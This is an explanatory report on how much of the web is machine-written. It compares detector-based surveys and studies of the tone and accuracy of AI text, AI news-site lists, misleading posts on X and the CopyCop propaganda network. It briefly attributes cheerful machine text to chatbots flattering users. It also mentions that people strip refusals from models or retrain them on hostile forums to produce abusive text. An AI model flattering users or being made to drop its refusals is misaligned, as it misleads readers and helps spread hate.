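Figures from the Pew Research Center show how much the correction can matter. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 9.35% of the pages on .com domains in early 2026, compared with about 1.1% before ChatGPT came out. People wrote practically all of those earlier pages, so 1.1% is a fair estimate of the false-flag rate, which gives a specificity of 98.9%.

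If the detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, the prevalence is 0.0825 / 0.889, or 9.3%, which is close to the raw figure because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If it catches only 60%, the prevalence is 0.0825 / 0.589, or 14%. Which estimate is closer depends on the detector's sensitivity, which nobody can measure directly on the web because nobody knows which pages are machine-written.

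The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. Specificity measured on 2021 pages may be too high for 2026 if people have since picked up some of the chatbots' writing habits. Sensitivity may fall each time a new model comes out.

False flags matter most when machine-written text is rare. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites are machine-written and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of human-written sites. Out of 1,000 sites, it would flag 50 machine-written ones and nine or ten human-written ones, so about a sixth of the flagged sites would be human-written.

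A detector can be accurate enough for a survey but not for accusing a particular writer, because a survey can subtract the expected number of false flags without knowing which pages they are. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after awarding the prize, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the correction used in surveys can't show whether a flag on a single story is false.

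### A tenth of pages, or a quarter

Bestvater and colleagues found that 10% of English-language pages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. They took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. They did not correct the result for detector error.

Many of those pages are old, so the researchers also looked at pages published since ChatGPT's release. Open Pangram flagged 35% of them in the July 2026 snapshot. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, this figure is based on the 10% to 15% of pages that have a publication date in their code. Dated pages are not a random sample of the web and probably include a lot of news and blog posts, the kind of page people use chatbots to write. A study of new websites in the Internet Archive also arrived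 at 35%.

The researchers checked their detector by running 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial version. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because both classed the great majority as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The overall shares of pages classed as machine-written were still reasonably close, because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

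The largest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimated that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. It counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

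Unlike Bestvater and colleagues, they corrected for both kinds of error. Their statistical model extends the formula above by letting specificity vary with language, domain, text length and position in the web's network of links. They estimated false flags from the 30 snapshots from before 2022. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, although the researchers had set its threshold for a 1% false-flag rate on test texts. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

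Those old pages could in principle have included early machine-written text, so Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on a random sample of 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free detector, Open Pangram, had flagged. This is strong evidence that Open Pangram was wrong about those 1,593 pages.

The uncertainty range around the 23.6% estimate is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it assumes that the statistical model is right. Most versions of the model with different settings gave between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version that kept the detectors' error rates at their pre-2022 level gave 27.7% and fitted the data much worse. The reported model also gives a prevalence of about 2% in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so one or two percentage points of the 23.6% may be error that the correction failed to remove.

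### Where the machine-written pages are

Visokay and colleagues found that machine-written text was more common on domains with a lower PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how highly ranked those domains are. On the highest-ranked domains, such as WordPress.org, Yahoo and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text. The share rose at each step down the ranking and reached 27.5% on the lowest-ranked domains. The low-ranked domains in the sample include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service.

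The two lowest of the six tiers contain about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Someone who followed links at random would spend more time on highly ranked domains, so machine-written text would make up less than 23.6% of what they saw.

The prevalence of machine-written text was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. It was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. The estimate for pages with no English is much less reliable, because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the machine-written text in a multilingual test. That estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the model's settings, but the English estimate was always higher.

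The survey leaves out anything behind a login or inside an app, as well as sites that block crawlers, so it misses many of the major social networks. It also does not assess individual posts, because it counts a comment thread as one page if the thread is long enough to qualify. It therefore does not show how much of the hate on forums and social media is written by a model.

The 32.8% for English-only pages is more than three times the 10% from Bestvater and colleagues, although both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages at almost the same time. Much of the gap comes from which pages each team counted in the total. Bestvater and colleagues did not require a minimum amount of main text, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that their own detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of pages on a similar basis. They write that this range "brackets" the 10%, but the whole range is above 10%.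 A difference in thresholds may explain some of the remaining gap, since Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector also flagged over four times as large a share of old pages in English. The rest is unexplained.

### Whole sites

He and Govindan counted sites instead of pages. Their system, DeGenTWeb, looks for English-language sites where a model wrote most of the informational text with little human input. It takes 15 pages from each site, removes menus and repeated text, and runs Binoculars on the rest. A simple classifier then labels the site based on the spread of the 15 scores.

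Using several pages per site makes the result much more accurate. In the researchers' tests, the system missed 15.2% of machine-written sites when it used one page per site and 1.5% when it used 15. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites, which came from a 2014 crawl. If 5% of sites were machine-written, as in the earlier example, about one flagged site in 45 would be human, down from one in six.

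The researchers applied the system to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and classified 7.3% of them as mostly machine-written. The share was 20.9% among sites that first appeared in the sample in the first half of 2026, up from 2.0% among those from the second half of 2022. The system mostly does not count sites whose owners only used a model to polish their own writing. The researchers made 328 such sites to test this, and the system wrongly flagged at most three in any trial.

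Both figures are minimums, because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models. In September 2026 the website company Wix changed its AI site builder, and the researchers used it to make 67 new sites. DeGenTWeb detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

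Visokay and colleagues got a similar result when they used Binoculars as a second detector on English pages. In recent snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

He and Govindan identified a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of the machine-written sites they found, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Typical examples belong to plumbers, clinics and small software firms that want to fill a website cheaply. One group of 18 sites, whose advertising income went into a single account, had published over 290,000 posts on subjects such as eggs. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. CopyCop also uses invented authors, but this group was selling advertising space.

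Another 32 sites had no advertisements and existed to link to customers of SAPE, a Russian network through which site owners buy links that improve their search rankings. A site with machine-written text, a false author and a Russian connection can therefore be ordinary search spam, so counting such sites would be a poor way to measure propaganda.

### New articles

The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies rank in search engines. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated. Graphite took a random sample of 55,400 articles, including list-style articles, from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran them through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, another commercial detector, and averaged the results.

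All three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of test articles by three recent models. Correcting for the average error rates lowers the estimated share of machine-written articles from 49.9% to 49.6%, so detector error has little effect unless publishers disguise their text. If detectors missed 18% of all machine-written articles, the worst overall rate in Epoch AI's imitation test, the corrected estimate would be 60%.

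Press coverage has sometimes applied Graphite's figures to the whole web. TechRadar ran the headline *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, although its article correctly referred to newly published articles. The article covered an earlier version of the study, which used one detector and gave results that were 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes the gap between Graphite's figure and Pew's much lower one mainly to their samples. Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, which few people write with a chatbot, while Graphite kept only articles.

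| Survey | What it counted | Age | What qualifies | Detector error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | All | Generated or substantially edited | Not corrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date | Since ChatGPT | Generated or substantially edited | Not corrected | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text | All | Generated or edited | Corrected | 23.6% |
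| He and Govindan | English sites with enough prose | First archived in early 2026 | Mostly generated | Not corrected; a minimum | 20.9% |
| Graphite | English articles | Early 2026 | Mostly generated | Not corrected, but small | 49.9% |

Most of the differences are as expected. The machine-written share is higher in new material than in old, and higher in articles than in pages of all kinds. The 23.6% figure is the better single estimate for the web as a whole, because it covers all languages and corrects for error. Graphite's is more useful for predicting what a person publishing an article today will do.

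The surveys are not fully independent, because all except He and Govindan's rely on some version of Pangram. A fault in that detector would affect all the surveys that rely on it. The company behind Pangram gave Visokay and colleagues free credits but had no say in their research.

### Has the growth stalled?

Graphite's figures suggest that the share of new articles generated mainly by AI has levelled off. It was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* interpreted the figures the same way. But Visokay and colleagues report that the share of pages with machine-written or machine-edited text has grown faster recently, rising by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

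Both can be right, because Graphite measures what people are adding to the web and Visokay and colleagues measure everything on it. Even if the machine-written share of new pages stays constant, the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more machine-written text than the old ones they replace.

By the growth rates above, about 11% of pages contained machine-written text in January 2025. If new pages replace a fifth of the web each year and half of them are machine-written, the total would reach 22% to 23% by August 2026, close to the 23.6% that Visokay and colleagues estimated. This calculation is rough, because the one-fifth is an invented figure that happens to fit, and because it mixes figures for articles with figures for pages of all kinds. Still, it shows that the total could have grown this quickly without any increase in the share among new pages. It also implies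 that growth will slow as the total approaches half.

The acceleration is less certain than the rise. Visokay and colleagues have no pages from after 2021 that they know were written by humans, so an increase in flagged pages could mean either that machine-written text has become more common or that the detector wrongly flags more human text. Their main model assumes that the detector's specificity changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When they let it drift gradually in a small trial, the estimated prevalence fell towards the end of the period, to between 9% and 22%, and the data fitted both versions about equally well. The researchers accept that their latest figure depends on assuming a single change.

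The raw figures from Bestvater and colleagues also rose quickly, from 6.64% of .com pages in the second half of 2025 to 9.35% in the first half of 2026, the largest increase in their series. But they used Open Pangram too, so their figures don't rule out a change in that detector's error rate.

In He and Govindan's data, the share of mostly machine-written sites even fell after peaking at 25.0% among sites first archived in the first half of 2025. They suspect that site owners had switched to newer models whose text Binoculars cannot detect, which fits with their failure to catch any of the new Wix sites. Their sample for the first half of 2026 was also small, at 2,839 sites.

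Detector misses are less likely to explain Graphite's plateau, because Graphite tested its detectors on text from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and they caught nearly all of it. It did not test articles that a person had partly rewritten, so a shift from fully generated to heavily edited articles could look like a plateau. The share of new English articles that are mainly machine-written probably leveled off in early 2025, while the share of all pages is still rising.

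### What shows up in search results

Machine-written articles are much rarer in search results than among new articles. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It classified 14% of the articles in those results as AI-generated, and only 7% of those ranked first. The share was 18% among articles that ChatGPT and the search chatbot Perplexity cited.

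Surfer, the detector Graphite used for this study, had wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles in another Graphite test. If that rate applies here, correcting for it lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. More than half of the articles flagged at the top of the results would then be human-written.

Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI because AI-generated articles performed poorly in search. Comparing the search results with the 50% figure is not quite fair, though, because that figure covers only new articles. The search results included articles of any age, and nobody could have used ChatGPT to write those published before November 2022. Older articles have also had longer to collect links. Graphite found that human-written pages tended to rank higher than AI-generated ones for the same search term, but it did not compare pages of the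 same age. Graphite also sells search marketing, so it has an interest in showing that a cheap chatbot is no substitute for its services.

Graphite was highly confident that an article was AI-generated for 14.1% of results about productivity and 13.3% of those about cryptocurrency, but only 4.7% of news results. The news figure is about the same as Surfer's false-positive rate, though that rate was not measured for high-confidence verdicts alone. The low figure is mildly reassuring because news matters most for disinformation.

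He and Govindan found less of a penalty on Bing. They searched for 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, between February and August 2025, and looked at the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites with enough text to classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. Their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for the other sites. For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a machine-written site. The figures may differ for news or politics, since all the searches were for practical advice.

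Two thirds of the machine-written sites in the Bing results had existed before 2023. Some had switched from human writers to a model. Others had been abandoned before someone took over the domain, which other sites may still have linked to. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

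## How much of the machine-written web is hateful or false

Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of machine-written pages to see how many are hateful or false. The nearest substitutes are a study of new websites, which measured their mood and accuracy, and a study of long Reddit comments, which measured their tone. On those measures, machine-written text looked no worse than human writing, but both studies would have missed much of what people worry about. Other researchers have counted AI-generated news sites and misleading posts and found many, but their counts don't show what share of machine-written text these make up.

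### A sample of new websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they aimed to collect 10,000 addresses that the archive had first saved that month. They took at most one address from each host so that a few very large sites would not dominate the sample. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words, and used Pangram's commercial detector to identify AI-written text. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

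The paper calls these pages "newly published websites", which is slightly imprecise. The sample could also include new pages on old sites and old pages that the archive had not captured before.

The researchers then picked six common beliefs about what machine-written text is doing to the web. They asked 853 American adults, about 300 for each belief, whether they agreed. For each belief, they also chose a quantity to measure in the monthly samples and tested whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, positive or negative, and 0 means no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship, and the researchers counted anything below 0.05 as significant.

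| Belief | Agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Factual errors are becoming more frequent | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing feels sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
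| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Texts are longer but contain less | 60.7% | How far a text can be compressed | Close to 0 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles are disappearing | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the beliefs about shrinking ideas and cheerfulness passed the test. The most popular belief, that everyone's style is becoming the same, failed, although three-character sequences are a crude measure of style. People who rarely use AI were more pessimistic. Among those who took a side, 88.3% of infrequent users agreed with the statements, compared with 76.2% of regular users.

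### Cheerful pages

Dolezal and colleagues also compared pages directly and found that machine-written pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for other pages. This comparison is stronger evidence than the monthly correlation, because any two things that grew between 2022 and 2025 would correlate.

The researchers attribute the cheerfulness to chatbots' tendency to flatter and please their users. The purpose of the pages may also explain some of it, since many machine-written sites are selling something, and business websites are usually upbeat whoever writes them. A fair test of the chatbots' influence would compare machine-written and human-written sites of the same kind, such as plumbers' websites.

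Positive average sentiment is weak evidence about how much hateful content there is. If one page in a thousand were hateful and that share doubled, the proportion of positive pages would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a monthly sample. The study did not test for hate speech or toxicity. Its sentiment classifier also used only the first 500 characters of each page, so an article that opened pleasantly and became vicious later could have counted as positive.

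### What the fact-check could have detected

The paper's most reassuring finding, on errors, is also its least certain. To measure accuracy, the researchers had a language model pick up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. Each person checked claims from five articles, with some overlap so that the researchers could measure how much the checkers agreed.

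That makes at most 250 pages over the whole period, or seven or eight a month, so each month's error rate comes from fewer than 40 claims. Suppose fact-checkers could refute 5% of the claims on human-written pages and 10% of those on machine-written ones. As the machine-written share rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 6.75%. With 40 claims a month, chance would typically move the monthly figure by about three and a half percentage points in either direction, which is twice the size of that rise. The test could easily have missed a difference this large between human-written and machine-written pages.

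For errors, the paper reports only the monthly correlation. A direct comparison of the two kinds of page, which it reports for sentiment and similarity of meaning, would have been more sensitive.

The definition of an error was also narrow, counting only refuted claims. An invented event in a small town would usually have been missed because no reliable source would have contradicted it. The instructions to the model excluded opinions, predictions and vague statements, which are the forms that much propaganda and most slurs and racist generalisations take. The checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on their five articles, which is less than two minutes per claim if every article supplied five claims.

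The result is evidence against a large increase in blatantly false claims. If half the claims on machine-written pages had been refutable, the overall rate would have passed 20% by 2025, and even a small sample would probably have shown it. The result provides very little evidence about a moderate increase in errors, or about lies that are hard to check.

The fact-check doesn't prove the public wrong either. Survey respondents reported whether they were encountering false information more often, while the fact-check covered random pages, most of which few people will ever visit. Errors could become more common in what people read while staying constant across new pages as a whole. The published shares of respondents who agreed, disagreed and took no side on this question also add up to 110%, so the survey figures contain a mistake.

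### Long comments on Reddit

People post much of the web's abuse in comments, which the website study hardly covered. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined comments posted in 51 popular Reddit communities from January 2022 to December 2024. The researchers sorted the communities into five groups: information seeking, social support, discussion, identity and chit-chat. They kept 9,032,003 of the 38 million comments, those with at least 250 tokens (very roughly 190 words).

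Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, tests whether a text is more predictable to a language model than slightly altered versions of it, as machine writing tends to be. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. Lowering this threshold to 95% doubled their estimate, so their percentages are better for comparing communities than for judging how many comments are machine-written.

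The detector flagged the highest monthly share of comments as machine-written in r/teenagers, at 8.46% in February 2023. Some of the flagged comments there date from before ChatGPT and are repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to older text generators, but a detector might not distinguish such text from human spam. In r/askscience the share peaked at 6.33%. In political discussion, the highest monthly share was 1.28%, in r/politics in September 2023. The researchers suggest that people who come to argue want to express their views in their own words.

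The paper describes the discussion group as consistently the lowest users of machine-written text, but its totals don't quite fit this. The group's five communities supplied 16% of the long comments and, according to the paper's breakdown, about 21% of those flagged as machine-written, which would put their overall rate above the average for the 51 communities. The finding that the group's peak was low is more reliable. Even if the looser threshold doubled it, less than 3% of long comments in r/politics would have been machine-written in the peak month.

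To compare tone, the researchers used classifiers trained on Reddit comments to score social signals such as support, admiration and conflict. The flagged comments expressed more admiration and appreciation than human comments in all five groups. They were also more supportive in three groups, but less supportive in the discussion group. Human comments showed more conflict in the discussion and identity groups, where heated arguments are most likely. The researchers interpret this as a result of developers' efforts to keep chatbots from being confrontational.

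Readers' votes also suggest that the flagged comments were not mostly insults, although communities do sometimes vote up abuse. Votes on machine and human comments differed consistently in 26 of 102 combinations of community and month, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those 26.

### Hostile text the study would miss

The length requirement removed about three quarters of the comments, including most of those where hate speech would appear, because slurs and sneers rarely run to 190 words. The analysis would have excluded every one-line insult, even if someone had used a chatbot to produce thousands of them. La Cava and colleagues say that platforms with short posts, such as X, would need specialised detectors.

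Uncensored models are a subtler problem because they can sound very different from ordinary chatbots. A chatbot's warmth comes partly from being trained to be helpful and to refuse abuse, and people can remove the refusals or retrain the model on a hostile forum, as Kilcher did with GPT-4chan. The resulting text may also be harder to detect. When Dolezal and colleagues tested the detector Pangram, it failed to recognise the output of two old OpenAI models that just continued a text and had no training as chat assistants. This is only a hint, because the Reddit study used a different detector.

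If detectors do recognise the polite assistant style more easily, the finding about tone is partly circular. The study would have classified polite machine text as machine-written and hostile machine text as human, making machine text seem less hostile than it is.

Conflict is also a poor measure of hate, since people can quarrel over tax policy without being hateful and can write racist essays politely. The sample consists of large, popular communities, but anyone posting racist text in bulk would have more success in small or lightly moderated ones.

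### Lists of AI-generated news sites

Another approach is to look for the bad material directly and list it. In the best-known list, NewsGuard's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues counted 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026. NewsGuard lists a site if a model produces a substantial part of its content, it publishes without significant human oversight, it looks like an ordinary news site, and it does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

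A site can meet all four of those conditions without publishing a false story. NewsGuard says the sites often originate false claims about brands, politicians and public health, but a site that republished accurate football results under invented bylines would also qualify. The total therefore counts sites with unreliable publishing practices, and presumably fewer have spread a particular falsehood. Many of the sites exist to earn advertising money, much like the search spam that He and Govindan found.

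According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, NewsGuard's list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some of that growth probably came from finding existing sites faster. NewsGuard (2026) announced the total together with a new system in which Pangram's software scans for candidate sites and human analysts check them.

A French count shows how much the number of AI-generated news sites found depends on the search. Waugh's *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (2025) reports that Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology outlet Next, had found more than 4,000 such sites by July 2025, most of them in French. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, 2026) puts the total a year later at nearly 15,000. That is about five times as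 many as NewsGuard had found in 16 languages four months earlier, although Manach searched mainly in one. He probably looked harder or used a looser definition, since France is unlikely to have more of these sites than the rest of the world put together.

There are also fewer operators than sites. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, an average of at least 25 each.

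Neither list shows what share of the web its sites make up, because neither includes a total to compare them with. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contains pages from 33.1 million registered domains, of which 3,006 sites would be about 0.009% and 15,000 about 0.045%. But most domains belong to shops, clubs and companies that don't claim to publish news, and the share among news sites alone would be much larger. The lists are also surely incomplete, so both percentages are too low. It was similarly difficult to work out a share from CyberWell's 307 antisemitic posts.

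Growth rates can mislead because they don't show how much of a site's output is machine-written. La Cava and colleagues cite a study of 15 million news articles which found that, by mid-2023, AI-generated news had increased by 57% on mainstream sites and by 474% on misinformation and propaganda sites. This suggests that unreliable publishers adopted the technology faster, but a 474% rise could take a site's machine-written share from 1% to under 6%, or from 10% to 57%.

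### Misleading posts on X

Researchers who study X have a rough denominator, because users there flag misleading posts of every kind. Through Community Notes, volunteers write short notes explaining what is wrong with a post, and X displays a note once raters with differing viewpoints agree that it is helpful.

For *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify posts whose notes described the content as AI-generated, and found 6,024, or 7.3%.

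Only 12.63% of the misleading AI-generated posts had no image, video or animation attached, compared with 30% of the other misleading posts. That 12.63% is about 760 posts, or 0.9% of the whole sample, and some of those linked to a fake picture or video instead of containing a written lie.

The true number of chatbot-written posts could still be higher. A volunteer can point to a sixth finger in a fake photograph, but has no similar way to show that a chatbot wrote a sentence, and doesn't need to show this to correct the sentence. If a note only rebuts a false claim about a vaccine, the study counts the post as not AI-generated, even if a chatbot wrote it. The 0.9% is best read as the share of flagged posts that had no media attached and that somebody recognised as AI-made.

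The AI-generated posts were also milder than the rest. Nearly 19% were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the other misleading posts, and only 4% were about health, compared with 11%. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to rate the posts and checked its ratings against human judgements. The model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and about 5% of each group as highly harmful. After adjusting for the account and the subject, the researchers found that AI-generated posts received about 12% more views than other misleading posts.

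*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found a higher AI share among pictures and videos than the earlier study did. Using notes written up to January 2026, it classified 16.3% of flagged image posts and 12.8% of flagged video posts as AI-generated, or about 14% of the two combined. The earlier study's figure, leaving out posts without media, is 9%. AI-made pictures and videos probably became more common between the two studies, since Chrysidis and colleagues found a steady rise in the monthly numbers. But they also included notes that had never been rated helpful, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. In both image and video posts, the most common trick was still to put a false caption on genuine material. The study excluded posts without images or video, so it doesn't cover chatbot text.

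Both studies measure how much flagged misinformation is AI-generated. The share of AI-generated posts that are misleading could be far smaller, but neither study counted the AI-generated posts that nobody flagged. The 6,024 posts in the first study would be 0.6% of the AI-generated posts on X over its two years if there were a million in total, and 0.006% if there were 100 million. Both studies also leave out hateful posts that make no factual claim, because a note would have nothing to correct.

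### One propaganda network beside the whole web

CopyCop can be used for a rough estimate of how much of the web a single propaganda operation takes up, because investigators have described its publishing schedule. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reports that the network had uploaded a total of 19,000 articles as of March 2024, not counting those on DC Weekly. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* misreads this total as a monthly output of over 19,000 articles.

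The same report describes twelve websites and says that each appeared to upload an article automatically every hour. That allows an estimate of the monthly maximum:

12 sites × 24 articles a day × 30 days = 8,640 articles

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses its crawler had never visited before. CopyCop's articles would amount to about 4 in every million pages, or 12 in every million new ones. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the articles were also new, but it varies from month to month. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts only 479 million new addresses, which would raise the figure to 18 in a million.

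The publishing schedule is from early 2024, but the crawls are from 2026, and CopyCop grew much larger in between. If all 300 of the sites it added in 2025 published an article every hour, they would produce 216,000 articles a month, or about 310 in every million new pages (0.03%). This guess is deliberately high, because operators leave many of the sites idle.

The true share is smaller because Common Crawl copies only part of the web and would miss some of CopyCop's articles. Most of the articles are slanted rewrites of real news, so the share that is plainly false is smaller still. But CopyCop is one of an unknown number of networks, and the Pravda network is thought to publish more. Filling 1% of new pages would take about 30 networks of the enlarged size, all publishing every hour.

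Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, CopyCop would still be a tiny part of the machine-written web. But its share of all pages doesn't measure its influence. A few hundred articles can matter a great deal if hardly anyone else has written about their subject.

### What nobody has measured

Researchers could measure the hateful share of machine-written pages with fairly little work. People would read a random sample of pages that a detector had flagged as machine-written, such as the sample Dolezal and colleagues already have. If they read 3,000 pages and found no hate speech, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below one in a thousand. Measuring the false share would take longer, because someone would have to check each claim. A toxicity classifier could cover far more pages, but if hateful pages are rare, many of the pages it flagged would be false alarms,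 so people would still have to read them.

The share of the web that jailbroken chatbots have written is much harder to measure, and no study has produced even a rough estimate. A detector can suggest that a model wrote an article, but the article contains no record of the request that produced it. The same racist text could have come from a jailbreak, a plain request or an uncensored model.

An AI company could search the web for a random sample of the jailbroken answers produced on its own servers, much as OpenAI did with the tweets in the Rybar case. This would give a minimum estimate of how many were posted, because it would miss any that users had rewritten or shared in private groups. The method could not cover the output of uncensored models.

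Until someone measures how much of the web is hateful or false text from jailbroken chatbots, the only firm upper limit is the machine-written share of the web, which Visokay and colleagues put at 23.6% of pages. That limit is too loose to be useful, and the known cases suggest the real figure is much lower, because few of the people behind them seem to have needed a jailbreak.

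## Whether the content reaches people and persuades them

Even an exact count of hateful and false pages would be a poor measure of their effect on the public, because a page can persuade only people who read it. Researchers disagree about how much cheap generated text changes what people see and believe. Sceptics argue that adding more falsehood to the web makes little difference because it already held more than people wanted. Others expect coordinated AI accounts to do things that human propagandists could not afford, such as making a fringe opinion look popular in many communities at once.

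### Plenty of lies, little attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) set out the sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* They argue that producing more misinformation would increase its spread only if it had been scarce, or if many people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems to be true. Anyone can make up a story at no cost, and it is free to read, unlike much good journalism. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small, very active group consumes most of it. People in that group tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for stories that suit them.

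DC Weekly fits this account, since its operators had a free supply of professionally written partisan articles before they ever used a model.

Sceptics also think better-written fakes would change little, because most people get their news from a few well-known outlets and would never see the fakes. Simon and his co-authors cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained the advantage.

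The argument is strong for the average reader in a rich democracy, where most of its evidence comes from. Researchers who make it acknowledge that they have less data on other countries and that the effects there could be worse. An average can also hide harm, because the few people who read a lot of hateful or false material may be the ones most likely to act on it. People can also see such material without looking for it. The AI-generated antisemitic posts that CyberWell collected had over 30 million views, and it is unlikely that every viewer had sought them out.

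In a later paper, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) mention another possible exception. Generated text might have more influence in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that a few pages can dominate. They still see no reason it would do better there than text written by people. But it wouldn't need to do better if it let a propagandist fill the void in an afternoon, in a language few journalists write in.

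### The elections since 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in the 2023–24 election cycle. Simon and Altay conclude that there was nothing like the "tech-enabled Armageddon" some commentators had predicted, and that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

Election results are a crude measure of whether this content persuades people. Nobody can rerun the 2024 elections without AI, and nobody could detect a shift of half a percentage point in a national result, although it could decide a close one. Those elections are therefore good evidence against the most alarming predictions but weak evidence against a small effect.

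Experiments on political advertising are more informative because they have control groups. In one that Simon and Altay cite, researchers exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. A few generated articles are unlikely to persuade voters much more than hundreds of professional ads did. However, voters can recognise and discount an ad more easily than content from a fake neighbour or a fake newspaper.

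No comparable review of the 2025 and 2026 elections appears to exist yet. Investigators have described Russian campaigns before German state elections and the American midterms. Their reports cover what the operators published and how many people viewed it, but do not show whether anyone voted differently.

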